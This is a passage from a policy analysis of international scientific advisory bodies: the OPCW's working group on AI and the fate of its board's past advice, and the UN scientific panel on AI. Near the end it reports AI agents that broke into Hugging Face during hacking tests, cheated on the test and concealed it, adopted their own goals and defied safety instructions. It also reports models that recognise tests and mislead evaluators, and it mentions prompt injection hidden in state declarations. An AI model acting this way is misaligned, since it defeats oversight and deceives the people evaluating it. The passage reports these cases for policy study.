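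The group was also concerned about laboratories that need few people. In a cloud laboratory, robots at the provider's site carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. Lee, Persaud and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 organisations that offered this in 2025. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to run next. A customer who combined such services with a design tool could in principle develop and make a complex molecule without buying the ingredients or touching any equipment. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases would see only part of the work.

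The members therefore recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of digital warning signs, such as unusual queries on a synthesis-planning service or anonymous connections used for sensitive requests. The list would help only if someone kept records of this activity and checked them. Service providers hold most of this information, and open-source software run on a user's own computer may leave no record with any provider.

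The same tools could help the OPCW prepare. Known warfare agents have thousands of relatives that may be similarly lethal but fall outside the Schedules. The group suggested using AI to map them and to look for routes to warfare agents from unscheduled chemicals. A recent case shows why inspectors need to know about unlisted poisons. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had died from epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not in the Schedules. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explained that any use of a toxic chemical to harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. Chemists have been able to synthesise epibatidine since the 1990s, so nobody needed AI to find it. A map of the unknown relatives would help inspectors but would be very dangerous in the wrong hands,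 so the OPCW would have to guard it as closely as it guards states' declarations.

### The sixteen recommendations

The group sorted its recommendations into five areas.

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 1. Keep assessing developments in AI. 2. Follow automated laboratories and learn to evaluate them. |
| Outreach | 3. Strengthen links with other bodies that work on AI. 4. Keep a list of suppliers of AI tools for planning syntheses, especially those that do not check their users. 5. Form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. 6. List the signs of misuse. |
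| Verification | 7. Process declarations by machine, with human review. 8. Look for other parts of verification that AI could improve, such as finding anomalies. 9. Evaluate AI models for detecting and identifying chemicals. |
| Staff and training | 10. Hire data scientists and software engineers. 11. Train inspectors with virtual and augmented reality. 12. Simulate chemical plants and accidents. 13. Build a secure chatbot for staff. 14. Explore AI tools for mapping possible new threats. |
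| Help for member states | 15. Run a training programme on AI and data management. 16. Pair states that have advanced AI with states that do not. |

Ten of the recommendations call for action by the secretariat alone, and only the last calls for action by member states as well. The Director-General could therefore start on much of this without an Executive Council vote, although he would still need money. The secretariat would also be the main beneficiary of advice it had helped inform.

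### Machine processing of declarations

The most detailed of the verification proposals concerns the declarations of chemical facilities and activities that states have regularly sent the OPCW since 1997. About 90 states submit them, in six languages, and nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff have to enter the non-standard ones manually, which is slow and leads to errors. Much of the archive exists only on paper or as poor scans, so the secretariat cannot easily search its records for inconsistencies or trends.

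The group followed the example of the IAEA, whose safeguards department has begun to develop similar tools. Some of them use large language models, which the IAEA runs on computers with no connection to outside networks, and people make every decision. The software also preserves each document exactly as the state submitted it, mistakes included. This is a sensible rule, because software that silently corrected an odd figure might remove an inconsistency that an inspector needed to see. The software gives staff a confidence score for its reading.

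At the OPCW, the software would first turn each declaration into machine-readable text and translate it into English. A reviewer professionally fluent in both languages would check the translation, which is difficult in chemistry because one compound can have several names. The software would then extract the relevant data, and an expert would correct and approve each record before it entered a secure database. Staff could search it by meaning as well as by exact words, so a search for "organophosphorus chemical weapons" would also find entries on nerve agents. The system would log who had checked, approved and viewed each record.

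One early benefit would be finding transfer discrepancies, where one state's declared exports do not match another's declared imports. For example, one state might report selling 100 tonnes of a scheduled chemical to a neighbour that reports buying 60. The explanation may be harmless, such as part of the shipment leaving in December and arriving in January, but someone should ask about the other 40 tonnes. Software could compare all such pairs of reports far more quickly than staff can with the present records.

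The members warned that such a system might leak confidential data or that an attacker might copy the model. They also warned of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material given to a language model to distort its output. This risk is unusually direct for an inspectorate, because the documents come from the governments it is checking. The group proposed screening the input and monitoring the system. A person could also compare the result with the original as a further protection.

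Human reviewers who have approved hundreds of accurate records tend to stop reading carefully. The group described over-reliance on AI output as a form of misuse and wanted staff to learn to be sceptical of what the AI produces. It proposed a closely supervised pilot on a small number of declarations, to be expanded only as confidence grew. Citing the IAEA's experience, it said the secretariat should test the system against known data from the outset and set error rates that would trigger a systematic review.

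### Anomalies and spectra

Once the records are in a database, software could look for anomalies, such as a plant whose declared production changes sharply for no clear reason. The group was less specific about this step. It asked the secretariat to review its verification practices and identify where AI would help, and suggested anomaly detection, remote sensing, risk assessments for inspections and analysis of public data.

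False alarms would be the main practical difficulty. Suppose the database holds 10,000 entries, 10 of which conceal a violation, and the software finds 9 of those 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 109 entries, and only about one in twelve of those flags would be justified. Inspectors could check 109 entries, and doing so might well be worth the effort, but they could not treat a flag as evidence against a state. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, they would have about a thousand innocent entries to clear. The software also could not find an activity that leaves no trace in the declarations or other data it receives.

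Spectral analysis identifies a chemical from the pattern that an instrument such as a mass spectrometer produces. Analysts usually compare the pattern with a library of known ones, which works badly for a substance that nobody has recorded. AI could help by recognising features of related substances or by predicting the pattern a new molecule would produce. The group also saw a use for AI in combining readings from several sensors, including those on drones.

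The group recommended that the secretariat evaluate existing models, develop new ones where necessary, and test how well they work in remote monitoring. It also wanted the OPCW to consult its designated laboratories, the outside laboratories it has approved to analyse samples, and to have performance claims independently checked. This caution is justified because a wrong identification could lead to a false accusation that a government had used chemical weapons. A mistake in reading a declaration is easier to correct, since the original document remains on file.

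### From the report to a decision

The report is dated 3 March 2026. On 10 March the Director-General told the Executive Council that it was already on the OPCW's website, although the board still had to formally adopt it and he then had to endorse it. The OPCW issued a press release the next day, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, an online catalogue. Governments therefore received the group's findings before the full board had reviewed them.

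The board already had limited power over the text because it may not modify a working group's report, and this order of events reduced that power further. Once the report was public, the board could decline to adopt it but could no longer keep it from governments. The Director-General cannot rewrite the report either, but he decides which recommendations his staff will pursue. Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides on the report, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the group's work as purely scientific and technical and leave political considerations to the Director-General and member states.

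The first reactions from governments differed in tone. The European Union (2026) welcomed the report in a statement that 13 other countries supported. It wanted the work on AI to continue with all member states taking part and outside experts and civil society contributing. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. It looked forward to member states consulting on the recommendations and whether they were practical, and it stressed international cooperation in the peaceful uses of science. The Council cannot edit the experts' report, but if enough governments insist on consulting first, the secretariat may hesitate to act on it.

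Money is probably a greater obstacle. Member states approved the OPCW's budget for 2026 and 2027 before the end of 2025, so the report came too late to influence it. New specialists and a new declaration system would have to be funded through savings elsewhere, voluntary contributions or the next budget. In the same March statement, the Director-General spoke of severe financial constraints across international organisations. Late payments by member states had forced the secretariat to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025. He also warned that the secretariat might not be able to carry out all 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, partly because of rising travel costs. Governments might reasonably ask why the OPCW should buy software when it might not be able to afford all its inspections, although faster processing of declarations would free staff for other work.

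The board was due to meet from 5 to 8 May 2026, with the summaries of the AI group's meetings among its papers. By early October, neither a report of that session nor a response by the Director-General to the AI report was readily available. Either may still exist, because the OPCW's list of the board's documents is incomplete. It omits the Director-General's written response of June 2025 (OPCW, 2025), which followed the board's session of 1 to 4 April 2025 (*Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session*, OPCW, 2025).

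The OPCW also has a new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, who is named in that role in the UK Ministry of Defence's conference report *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. It is now up to her to accept or set aside the recommendations that remain open, which she did not commission.

Some related work is under way, but it is hard to attribute to the group. In 2025, before the group had reported, the secretariat introduced an AI-supported platform that searches scientific publications, patents and news for relevant technology. In September 2026 China opened a four-day international workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou. According to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026), a Chinese vice minister offered to help developing countries close gaps in digital skills. This resembles the group's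 last two recommendations, but China had already hosted the group in 2025 and may have planned such work independently.

### Keeping the assessment up to date

The group concluded that AI changes too quickly for any single time-limited assessment to be sufficient. It added that many of the important advances in AI come from outside chemistry, so the OPCW, as an organisation of chemists, can easily miss them or misjudge what they mean for its work.

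The group's timetable supports this conclusion. Nearly 20 months passed between the announcement in July 2024 and the report. The last full meeting was more than five months before publication, and the board was to discuss the text two months after that. This was fast by the OPCW's standards, since the group had only half the usual time. The working group on chemical forensics, which began a year earlier, finished its mandate on the same day and was still preparing its report in March.

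The group recommended continuous monitoring instead of one large study. It suggested periodic assessments by secretariat staff, expert meetings, board focus groups on particular subjects, or some combination of these. It did not suggest a permanent panel on AI.

Staff assessments would be the easiest to repeat, but the secretariat would first need to hire people who understand AI, and they might have to criticise the methods of the Director-General they work for. A meeting of outside experts can be quick. The secretariat published its account of the two-day April 2024 meeting within a month. But ten people cannot hear 26 presentations or negotiate detailed recommendations in two days. Focus groups of the board would be more independent than staff, but the board's 25 members have to cover all the science relevant to the Convention and would probably need outside specialists and donors again.

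The members also wanted the list of warning signs to be a "living resource" that the OPCW would revise with governments and technical experts. This is a more practical way to continue the work than a general promise to monitor, because people who use the list will notice when it is out of date. The group did not specify how often the wider assessments should take place or who should call for them, so a Director-General could let the subject lapse without rejecting the recommendation.

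## What happened to the OPCW board's advice

It is too early to tell whether the OPCW will act on the AI group's report, but the board's older advice has had time to take effect or be forgotten. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Fifth Session* (2017), Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü told the members that states might not embrace all of their advice, but that the discussion it provoked kept policymakers better informed. On some subjects, the advice had considerably more effect than that.

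### Riot control agents

Police use riot control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray, to disperse crowds. The Convention allows this but forbids using these agents as a method of warfare. Each state must declare every chemical it holds for riot control and report any change within 30 days. The Convention defines such an agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects "which disappear within a short time following termination of exposure". The Convention does not list such agents or specify how short the time must be.

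By 2013 states had declared 14 chemicals under this definition. That June the Director-General asked the board to check a longer draft list, which the secretariat wanted to give states as a guide. The draft combined the 14 chemicals, an older list by one of the board's working groups, and a survey of agents that researchers had studied or companies sold. The members added their own candidates, which brought the total to 59, and compared the toxicology of each with the treaty's definition.

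They found that 17 of the 59 qualified. Most of these irritate the eyes, skin and airways by activating two known receptors in the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Less familiar chemicals were harder to judge because animal tests do not always predict effects on people, and few of the candidates had been through the kind of testing a new drug receives.

The board thought that three of the 14 declared chemicals, Adamsite, 2-bromoethyl acetate and 4'-chloroacetophenone, had a high probability of causing death or permanent harm. States had declared their holdings of Adamsite, an arsenic compound, in different ways, and the OPCW's annual report for 2013 includes 0.35 tonnes of it among declared chemical weapons. The board had already examined Adamsite in 1999 and 2000 and concluded that nobody should use it for riot control any longer. But it accepted that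 a country might keep a few tonnes in non-weaponised form, and it declined to discuss the legal consequences.

The secretariat gave states the 17 names in the OPCW's *Declaration of Riot Control Agents* (2014) on 1 May 2014, less than eleven months after the request. The two-page note did not mention that three chemicals already declared had failed, so a government that held Adamsite had to notice for itself that Adamsite was missing from the list.

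The board's reasoning appeared almost three years later, in the OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2017). By then the board had considered and rejected a sixtieth candidate, piperine. The board suggested that states also receive the list of 43 rejected chemicals, with advice not to declare them as riot control agents. This second list would have been more useful than the first to a government with old stocks.

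The effect on declarations is hard to see. The annual reports give the number of states that had declared each type of agent.

| Agent | End of 2013 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CS, the most common tear gas | 118 | 119 |
| CN, an older tear gas | 71 | 64 |
| CR | 13 | 14 |
| Pepper extracts and related compounds | 27, as one group | 26 for oleoresin capsicum, 16 for capsaicin, 13 for PAVA |
| Other types | 15 | 12 |

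The largest change is the drop in states declaring CN, but CN is on the approved list, so the board's advice cannot explain it. Declarations of "other types" also fell, as they would if a few governments had dropped unsuitable chemicals. But in the OPCW's report on 2024 that category also includes mixtures of the common agents, and neither report names the chemicals in it. The secretariat now counts the pepper-based agents separately, as the board's list does.

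The list also did not address how police may use these agents. Crowley (2018), in *Stop Turning a Blind Eye to Tear Gas Misuse*, complained that member states had not publicly raised any case of misuse at the OPCW. None of the organization's policy-making organs had addressed what the Convention means by "law enforcement". The board could identify which chemicals were riot control agents, but only governments could settle the limits on their use.

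The board has given other technical clarifications of this kind, and the secretariat has passed them on. The OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a guide to the Schedules, repeats the board's advice not to identify chemicals only by their Chemical Abstracts Service numbers, the registry numbers that chemists and customs officers use. For example, one of the 17 riot control agents exists in two forms, which differ only in the arrangement of the atoms around two double bonds, and each has its own number. An official who searched for one number would miss the other form.

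### The verification group

The working group on verification met from early 2013 and adopted its report on 7 May 2015. The board endorsed the report in June, and the OPCW published it as *Verification* (2015). In August the Director-General told the Executive Council that he agreed with the report, according to the OPCW's note to the Council. However, he could not carry out all of its recommendations himself.

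In October 2015 the board's chair, Christopher Timperley, presented four of its recommendations to the delegates who deal with industrial inspections. In his slides, *Recommendations on verification from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)* (Timperley, 2015), he proposed action by states. One recommendation was to add remote and automated monitoring to the list of approved inspection equipment. This equipment records activity at a site while no inspector is there. It had proved useful during the OPCW's missions to Syria in places that inspectors could not easily reach, and it could also save staff time.

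SAGSI had given the IAEA similar technical advice in 1993, and the IAEA could act on it without a decision by all its members. The OPCW board's advice had to pass a political stage because the Conference has to approve the OPCW's equipment list.

In early 2017, governments were still discussing the verification report in a working group on the OPCW's future priorities. The board's vice-chair, Cheng Tang, briefed them, and several states took an interest in some of the recommendations. But only 12 states, from three of the five regional groups, spoke at the group's latest session at the time. The five-yearly review of the Convention in November 2018 was the natural occasion to endorse such proposals, but it ended without an agreed final document. In 2024 the secretariat was still supporting consultations on how to adapt industry inspections, after seeing some agreement on the subject at the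 2023 review.

The Director-General accepted the whole report, but states deferred at least the part on remote monitoring. Refusing it outright would have required someone to put the proposal to a decision. Delay was easier for governments because nobody had to explain an objection.

The secretariat could act sooner on its own laboratory. According to the OPCW's report of the board's April 2016 session, the Director-General named stronger laboratory capabilities as one outcome of the three recent working groups, on verification, education, and the convergence of chemistry and biology. He did not say which group had recommended what. The laboratory's staff also had good reasons to want better instruments.

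### Finding out where a chemical came from

Routine analysis shows whether a sample contains a chemical such as sarin. After an attack, investigators also want to know how the sarin was made and whether it came from a known stockpile. They try to answer these questions by analysing the small amounts of other substances in the sample, a method called chemical forensics.

Some of those substances reveal the method of production. Sulfur mustard, the blister agent of the First World War, can be made by the Levinstein process, which combines ethylene with a sulfur chloride and leaves a large share of sulfur-rich by-products. Mustard made from thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical, has different and usually fewer by-products. An analyst who finds the Levinstein by-products can therefore rule out some sources, although anyone who knows the process could have used it.

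Additives and impurities in the ingredients can narrow the search further. Syria's sarin programme used hexamine to absorb the acid that forms in the last step of production, and states have declared about 78 tonnes of it to the OPCW as part of their chemical weapons. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations reported on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun that April. Its laboratories had found that samples from the attack contained impurities also present in an ingredient from Syria's declared stockpile. The investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia disputed the findings and blocked the renewal of the investigation's mandate in the Security Council.

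A match of this kind is a matter of probability. Suppose that a certain pattern of impurities appears in 90% of samples from one stockpile and in 2% of samples made elsewhere. The strength of a match is the ratio of the two figures:

0.90 / 0.02 = 45.

Suppose also that other evidence puts the odds that the sample came from this stockpile at one to four, a probability of 20%. The match multiplies the odds by 45, to about 11 to one, a probability of 92%. But if 20% of samples from elsewhere had the same pattern, the ratio would be only 4.5, and the probability would rise only to 53%.

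The conclusion depends heavily on how common the pattern is in other sources. Investigators can estimate this only from a good collection of reference samples, and few laboratories can hold nerve agents from many different producers. Even a very strong match identifies only a stockpile or a production method. Somebody could have stolen the material, so investigators need other evidence to establish who used it.

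The board began this work before the OPCW had much authority to use the results. It held a workshop on chemical forensics in 2016. At its March 2017 meeting, it heard a presentation on statistical methods for weighing chemical evidence, and the Director-General asked it to review the terms of reference for a working group on investigative science. The group met four times in 2018 and 2019 and reported in December 2019.

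Meanwhile, in June 2018, a special session of the Conference voted, against Russian opposition, to let the secretariat identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The secretariat set up an investigation team, which issued its first findings in April 2020. The working group was well timed to help, but the board did not have to persuade anyone that the subject mattered, because the new mandate came from the attacks in Syria and the end of the joint investigation with the United Nations.

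A second group, on chemical forensics, held five meetings in 2024 and 2025. Its report was still unfinished in March 2026, so the only public record of its work was the meeting summaries. The Director-General commissioned this group four years after the first had finished, which suggests that the first left important questions open.

Inspectors now have a larger reference library. Their portable instruments compare each sample with the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which the Council must approve, and cannot easily identify a substance that the database lacks. In early 2001 the board recommended adding certain unscheduled chemicals, mainly to help with challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. It gave first priority to the breakdown products of scheduled chemicals, because an inspector who arrives late may find nothing else. Riot control agents and old chemical weapons came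 next, followed by salts of scheduled chemicals and by-products of their synthesis.

The board also proposed that the database include only unscheduled chemicals that industry does not widely use, because otherwise the instruments might reveal a company's confidential business or raise false alarms. In 2017 the board asked the OPCW to consider including all 60 of its riot control candidates. In 2024 the Council approved two lists of data on unscheduled chemicals and the removal of some older data. The annual report does not name the chemicals or credit the board, but the board had proposed the same measure more than twenty years earlier, and it directly affects what inspectors can identify.

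More demanding samples go to the designated laboratories, and the OPCW prepares and tests methods at its own laboratory. That laboratory moved in 2023 to a new building, the ChemTech Centre, which governments largely paid for with voluntary contributions. In April 2024 the Dutch accreditation body assessed the laboratory against the international standards for testing laboratories and for running proficiency tests, and found one minor fault, in a table of cross-references, which the staff corrected.

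Toxins from living organisms show how much has to be in place before advice on a new capability can take effect. In March 2017, Brigitte Dorner of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, told the board why these toxins are hard to test for. The castor plant makes ricin and a much less toxic protein that is about 90% identical, so a test has to tell the two apart. Quick field tests can produce many false positives and false negatives. Laboratories also lacked certified reference materials, common procedures and regular proficiency tests, so their results were hard to compare. A board working group on biotoxin analysis met from 2021 and reported in April 2023. Its members could recommend better methods, but laboratories in many countries still had to produce the reference materials and practise with them.

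### Chemicals that act on the brain

The 17 riot control agents irritate nerve endings. Other chemicals, such as anaesthetics and strong opioids, act on the central nervous system and make people drowsy or unconscious. Some security services have been interested in using them to overpower hostage-takers. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid aerosol into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen held more than 800 people. Over 120 hostages died, most from the effects of the gas.

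The danger is that the dose is hard to control in a large room. Suppose a drug kills at ten times the amount that makes a person unconscious. An anaesthetist watching one patient can stay well within that margin. In a large room, someone near an air vent might breathe five times the average concentration for twice as long as others, and so receive ten times the average dose. People also differ in age, weight and health. Police who used enough of the drug to stop the gunmen could not avoid killing some of the people they wanted to rescue.

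The Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for law enforcement if the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. It does not say whether an aerosolised anaesthetic can ever meet this condition. The OPCW's *Central Nervous System Acting Chemicals* (2017) collects the board's statements on the subject over many years. In 2003 the board gave cautious advice to keep watching. It noted concern about new "non-lethal" agents and said that the science was changing rapidly, but also pointed out that the Convention had specific provisions on law enforcement. In its report for the 2013 review the board was more direct and objected to the term "non-lethal" for chemicals of this kind.

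The board's statements were collected in a paper for a side event at the Conference in November 2017, where its chair spoke. By then the members had little new to add on the science. Australia and other governments had been seeking a common position since 2014 and could use the statements to argue that safe use of such aerosols was not realistic.

The Executive Council backed a draft decision in March 2021. The Conference voted on it that December, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, a record of the session, and adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The decision sets out the understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

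The opponents, including Russia, argued that the text in effect changed the Convention without using its amendment procedure, and that states should settle such a matter by consensus. The supporters replied that they were only interpreting a condition already in the treaty. Both positions have some force, because the treaty requires a judgement about which types of chemical suit law enforcement but has no provision for a majority to make that judgement for everyone.

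The dispute was also about particular countries, so few governments can have voted on toxicology alone. The US government's *Condition 10(c) Report* describes an American-led effort as partly a direct response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes. At the same session, 45 states pressed Russia over the 2020 poisoning of Alexei Navalny, and the United Kingdom accused it of attacking other states and the secretariat instead of answering.

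The decision makes it harder for a government to defend using an aerosol like the one in Moscow as ordinary police work. It added no chemicals to the Schedules and gave inspectors no new routine task. The 43 states that opposed it or abstained may also give it less weight. The board had supplied the scientific grounds long before the vote, which suggests that something other than the science held states back.

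### The new nerve agents of 2019

Novichok agents are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, described them publicly and later published structures in a book. The board considered these claims before the 2013 review and reported that it had insufficient information to comment on the agents' existence or properties. This answer was defensible because the board's scientists depended on published work and on what governments chose to tell them. It also meant that the Schedules did not change.

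In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. On 2 May the Director-General asked all member states for information on new types of nerve agents, a request included in the OPCW's list of the board's documents. The board sent him advice on the subject that July.

Governments proposed and decided the changes to Schedule 1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia made its own proposal. The Council supported the first proposal in January 2019. Its support could have been enough under the Convention's quick procedure, but Russia objected, so the matter went to the Conference. In November 2019, after Russia had revised its proposal, the Conference adopted both by consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020.

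The board's terms of reference have it advise on proposed changes to the Schedules, and the 2018 request gave it a part in the preparation. But the structures came from states, some of which probably knew far more about the agents than the board did. The board's advice is very unlikely to have caused the change, since an attack in a European city and the interest of several powerful governments are enough to explain it.

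The board's earlier clarification on registry numbers became more important afterwards, because most of the new entries cover families of related chemicals. A family's members share a common core but differ in the carbon chains attached to it. According to the secretariat's 2019 guide, every combination of the listed groups counts as scheduled unless the Schedule exempts it. Many members have never been made and may have no registry number, so a list of numbers could not define the entry.

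Even a broad entry can leave out similar chemicals. In October 2020 the OPCW found that the substance used against Navalny resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not itself on the Schedules. Using it as a poison was still prohibited, as with epibatidine. But states do not have to declare unscheduled agents of this type as they do Schedule 1 chemicals, so routine inspections would be less likely to reveal them.

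### The education group

The clearest result of any working group was a new institution, the Advisory Board on Education and Outreach. The working group on the subject, whose meetings the United Kingdom helped fund under a January 2013 agreement, reported in November 2014. By June 2015 the Director-General had recommended a permanent advisory board to the Executive Council, according to the OPCW's report of that month's session. The board began work on 1 January 2016.

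Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* credits the Scientific Advisory Board with the groundwork and puts the new board's membership at 15, with four from Asia, four from Western Europe and other states, three from Africa, two from Eastern Europe and two from Latin America. In 2024 the new board met twice, advised on teaching materials and worked on a core syllabus for university courses about the Convention.

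The proposal was cheap, it did not oblige any state to accept new inspections, and nobody objected in principle to teaching chemists about the treaty. The Director-General also wanted it. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether the same governments would accept advice that placed burdens on them.

### Which advice changed practice

The OPCW's internal auditors use software to track each of their recommendations, and by 2024 managers had carried out 66.4% of those from the previous five years. The annual report that gives this figure also describes the Scientific Advisory Board's recommendations and mentions the Director-General's reply, but it gives no such figure for them. The Director-General published a report in September 2014 on the follow-up to the scientific recommendations made to the 2013 review, so regular reporting would be possible.

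The percentage of the board's recommendations that were carried out would need careful interpretation. It would give a recommendation to monitor a technology the same weight as one to approve new equipment, which is much harder to carry out. The board also talks to the secretariat's staff while preparing its advice, and in March 2017 the Director-General encouraged it to learn what they needed. A high percentage might therefore show only that the board had recommended what the staff already planned to do. For instance, it recommended the working group on AI in May 2024, a month after the Director-General held his own expert meeting on AI.

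| Subject | Advice | Response | What changed | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot control agents | 17 chemicals qualify (2014); 43 do not (2017) | Secretariat sent states the list of 17 in May 2014 | States have a reference list; no clear effect on declarations | None obvious |
| Verification | Report of 2015, including remote monitoring | Director-General agreed in August 2015; states were still discussing it in 2017 | Better laboratory capabilities; no quick decision on remote monitoring | Experience in Syria |
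| Forensics | Database advice (2001 and 2017); working groups from 2018 and 2024 | Council approved more data in 2024; the second group followed the first | Instruments can recognise more unscheduled chemicals | Attacks in Syria; the 2018 mandate; donors |
| Chemicals acting on the central nervous system | Statements from 2003 to 2017 | States voted 85 to 10 in 2021 | A shared understanding among most states that voted | Campaign by Australia and others; concern about Russia and Iran |
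| New nerve agents | Too little information before 2013; further advice in 2018 | States adopted two proposals in 2019 | New entries in Schedule 1 | The Salisbury attack |
| Education | Report of 2014 | Director-General recommended a new board in 2015 | Permanent advisory board since 2016 | His own support for the idea |

The board's technical clarifications got the quickest official response, because the Director-General had asked for them and could issue them without a vote. The board also deserves the most credit for these, since nobody else was likely to review the toxicology of 59 irritants. But the clarification on riot control agents was voluntary, and after ten years its effect on what states declare is uncertain.

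Advice on new capabilities has probably changed inspectors' work more, though far more slowly, because acting on it takes money, trained laboratories and often the Council's approval. Progress came when an outside event made the need obvious, as the attacks in Syria did for forensics. The board could not create that demand, but its earlier work gave the secretariat something to build on.

The board had the least influence on politically contested matters. Governments acted on Novichok agents within two years of the Salisbury attack, although the board had earlier been unable to say anything useful about them. After the board's first statement on central nervous system chemicals, governments took eighteen years to adopt an understanding, and then only by a vote. The board's statements still helped the governments that wanted a decision, because opponents had to argue about law and procedure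 instead of claiming that aerosols of these chemicals were safe.

Whether the board's advice is acted on depends less on its subject than on who has to act. The Director-General can issue a clarification on his own authority, but an equally technical proposal on monitoring equipment can wait for years if the Conference has to agree. In July 2024 the Council decided to put emerging technologies on the agenda of all its regular sessions. This makes it a little harder for such proposals to be forgotten, because governments now have a regular opportunity to ask what happened to the board's advice.

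## Scientific panels and verification proposals that exist for AI

SAGSI and the OPCW's board advise existing inspectorates, but as of mid-November 2026, no international body verifies an agreement on AI. The governments that want one have only proposed to explore the idea. Scientists assess AI for governments through a United Nations panel and a separate international report, and researchers have described in some detail how inspections might work.

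### The United Nations panel

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, a pact on digital cooperation. The General Assembly adopted the panel's terms on 26 August 2025 after several months of negotiation, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. The annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments.

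The panel's 40 members serve for three years. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, are the co-chairs. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they served in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution, including the UN. He also mentioned safeguards against conflicts of interest.

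The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, whereas the heads of the IAEA and the OPCW choose their own advisers. This gives the panel a broader political base, but the Inquirer quotes an American representative who objected to the "nontransparent" way the UN had chosen it and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report of July 2026 that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Methods for evaluating AI systems were underdeveloped, and the institutions that could assess them independently were "embryonic". Most countries lacked the expertise to examine the most capable models.

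The members also warned that leading AI systems were becoming better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem, because nuclear material cannot recognise a test. An AI inspectorate that relied on testing finished models would have to allow for it.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members describe their job as recording agreement and disagreement among scientists. The OPCW board's rules go a little further by requiring reports to reflect minority views within the board itself "as appropriate".

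### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel issued its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It concerned an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to dpa-AFX, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some hid their attempts to cheat on the test.

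*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises two lessons the panel's members drew from the incident. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

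The brief appeared about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the OPCW's working group on AI took nearly 20 months from announcement to report. The panel could work quickly partly because others had already investigated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published the same figures for agents and messages in August. The panel also released the brief as an advance, unedited version.

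Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and had neglected the established remedy of holding companies liable. They also questioned its choice of case and called the panel opaque. The first charge is only partly fair. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage of the brief on failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all of which were the company's responsibility. But security failures and legal liability are separate subjects, and a panel can influence policy through what it studies and how it frames it, even if it makes no policy recommendations.

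### What the panel cannot do

The panel may not prescribe policy. Its members came close to doing so in September, when they suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, but they left governments to decide how to respond.

The panel also has no power to demand confidential data. Its task is to analyse existing research, and a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a company to disclose its records. After the brief appeared, Guterres encouraged experts from the leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX. SAGSI's members, by contrast, advise a secretariat that holds confidential information from inspections, and the OPCW's board has rules for handling such material.

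The UN panel chooses the subjects of its briefs, so it could review the published research on, say, monitoring computer chips. Judging an inspection method in use is a different task. The OPCW's board can assess the secretariat's methods when the Director-General asks, and it can question the staff who apply them, but the UN panel has no inspectors to question.

### The International AI Safety Report

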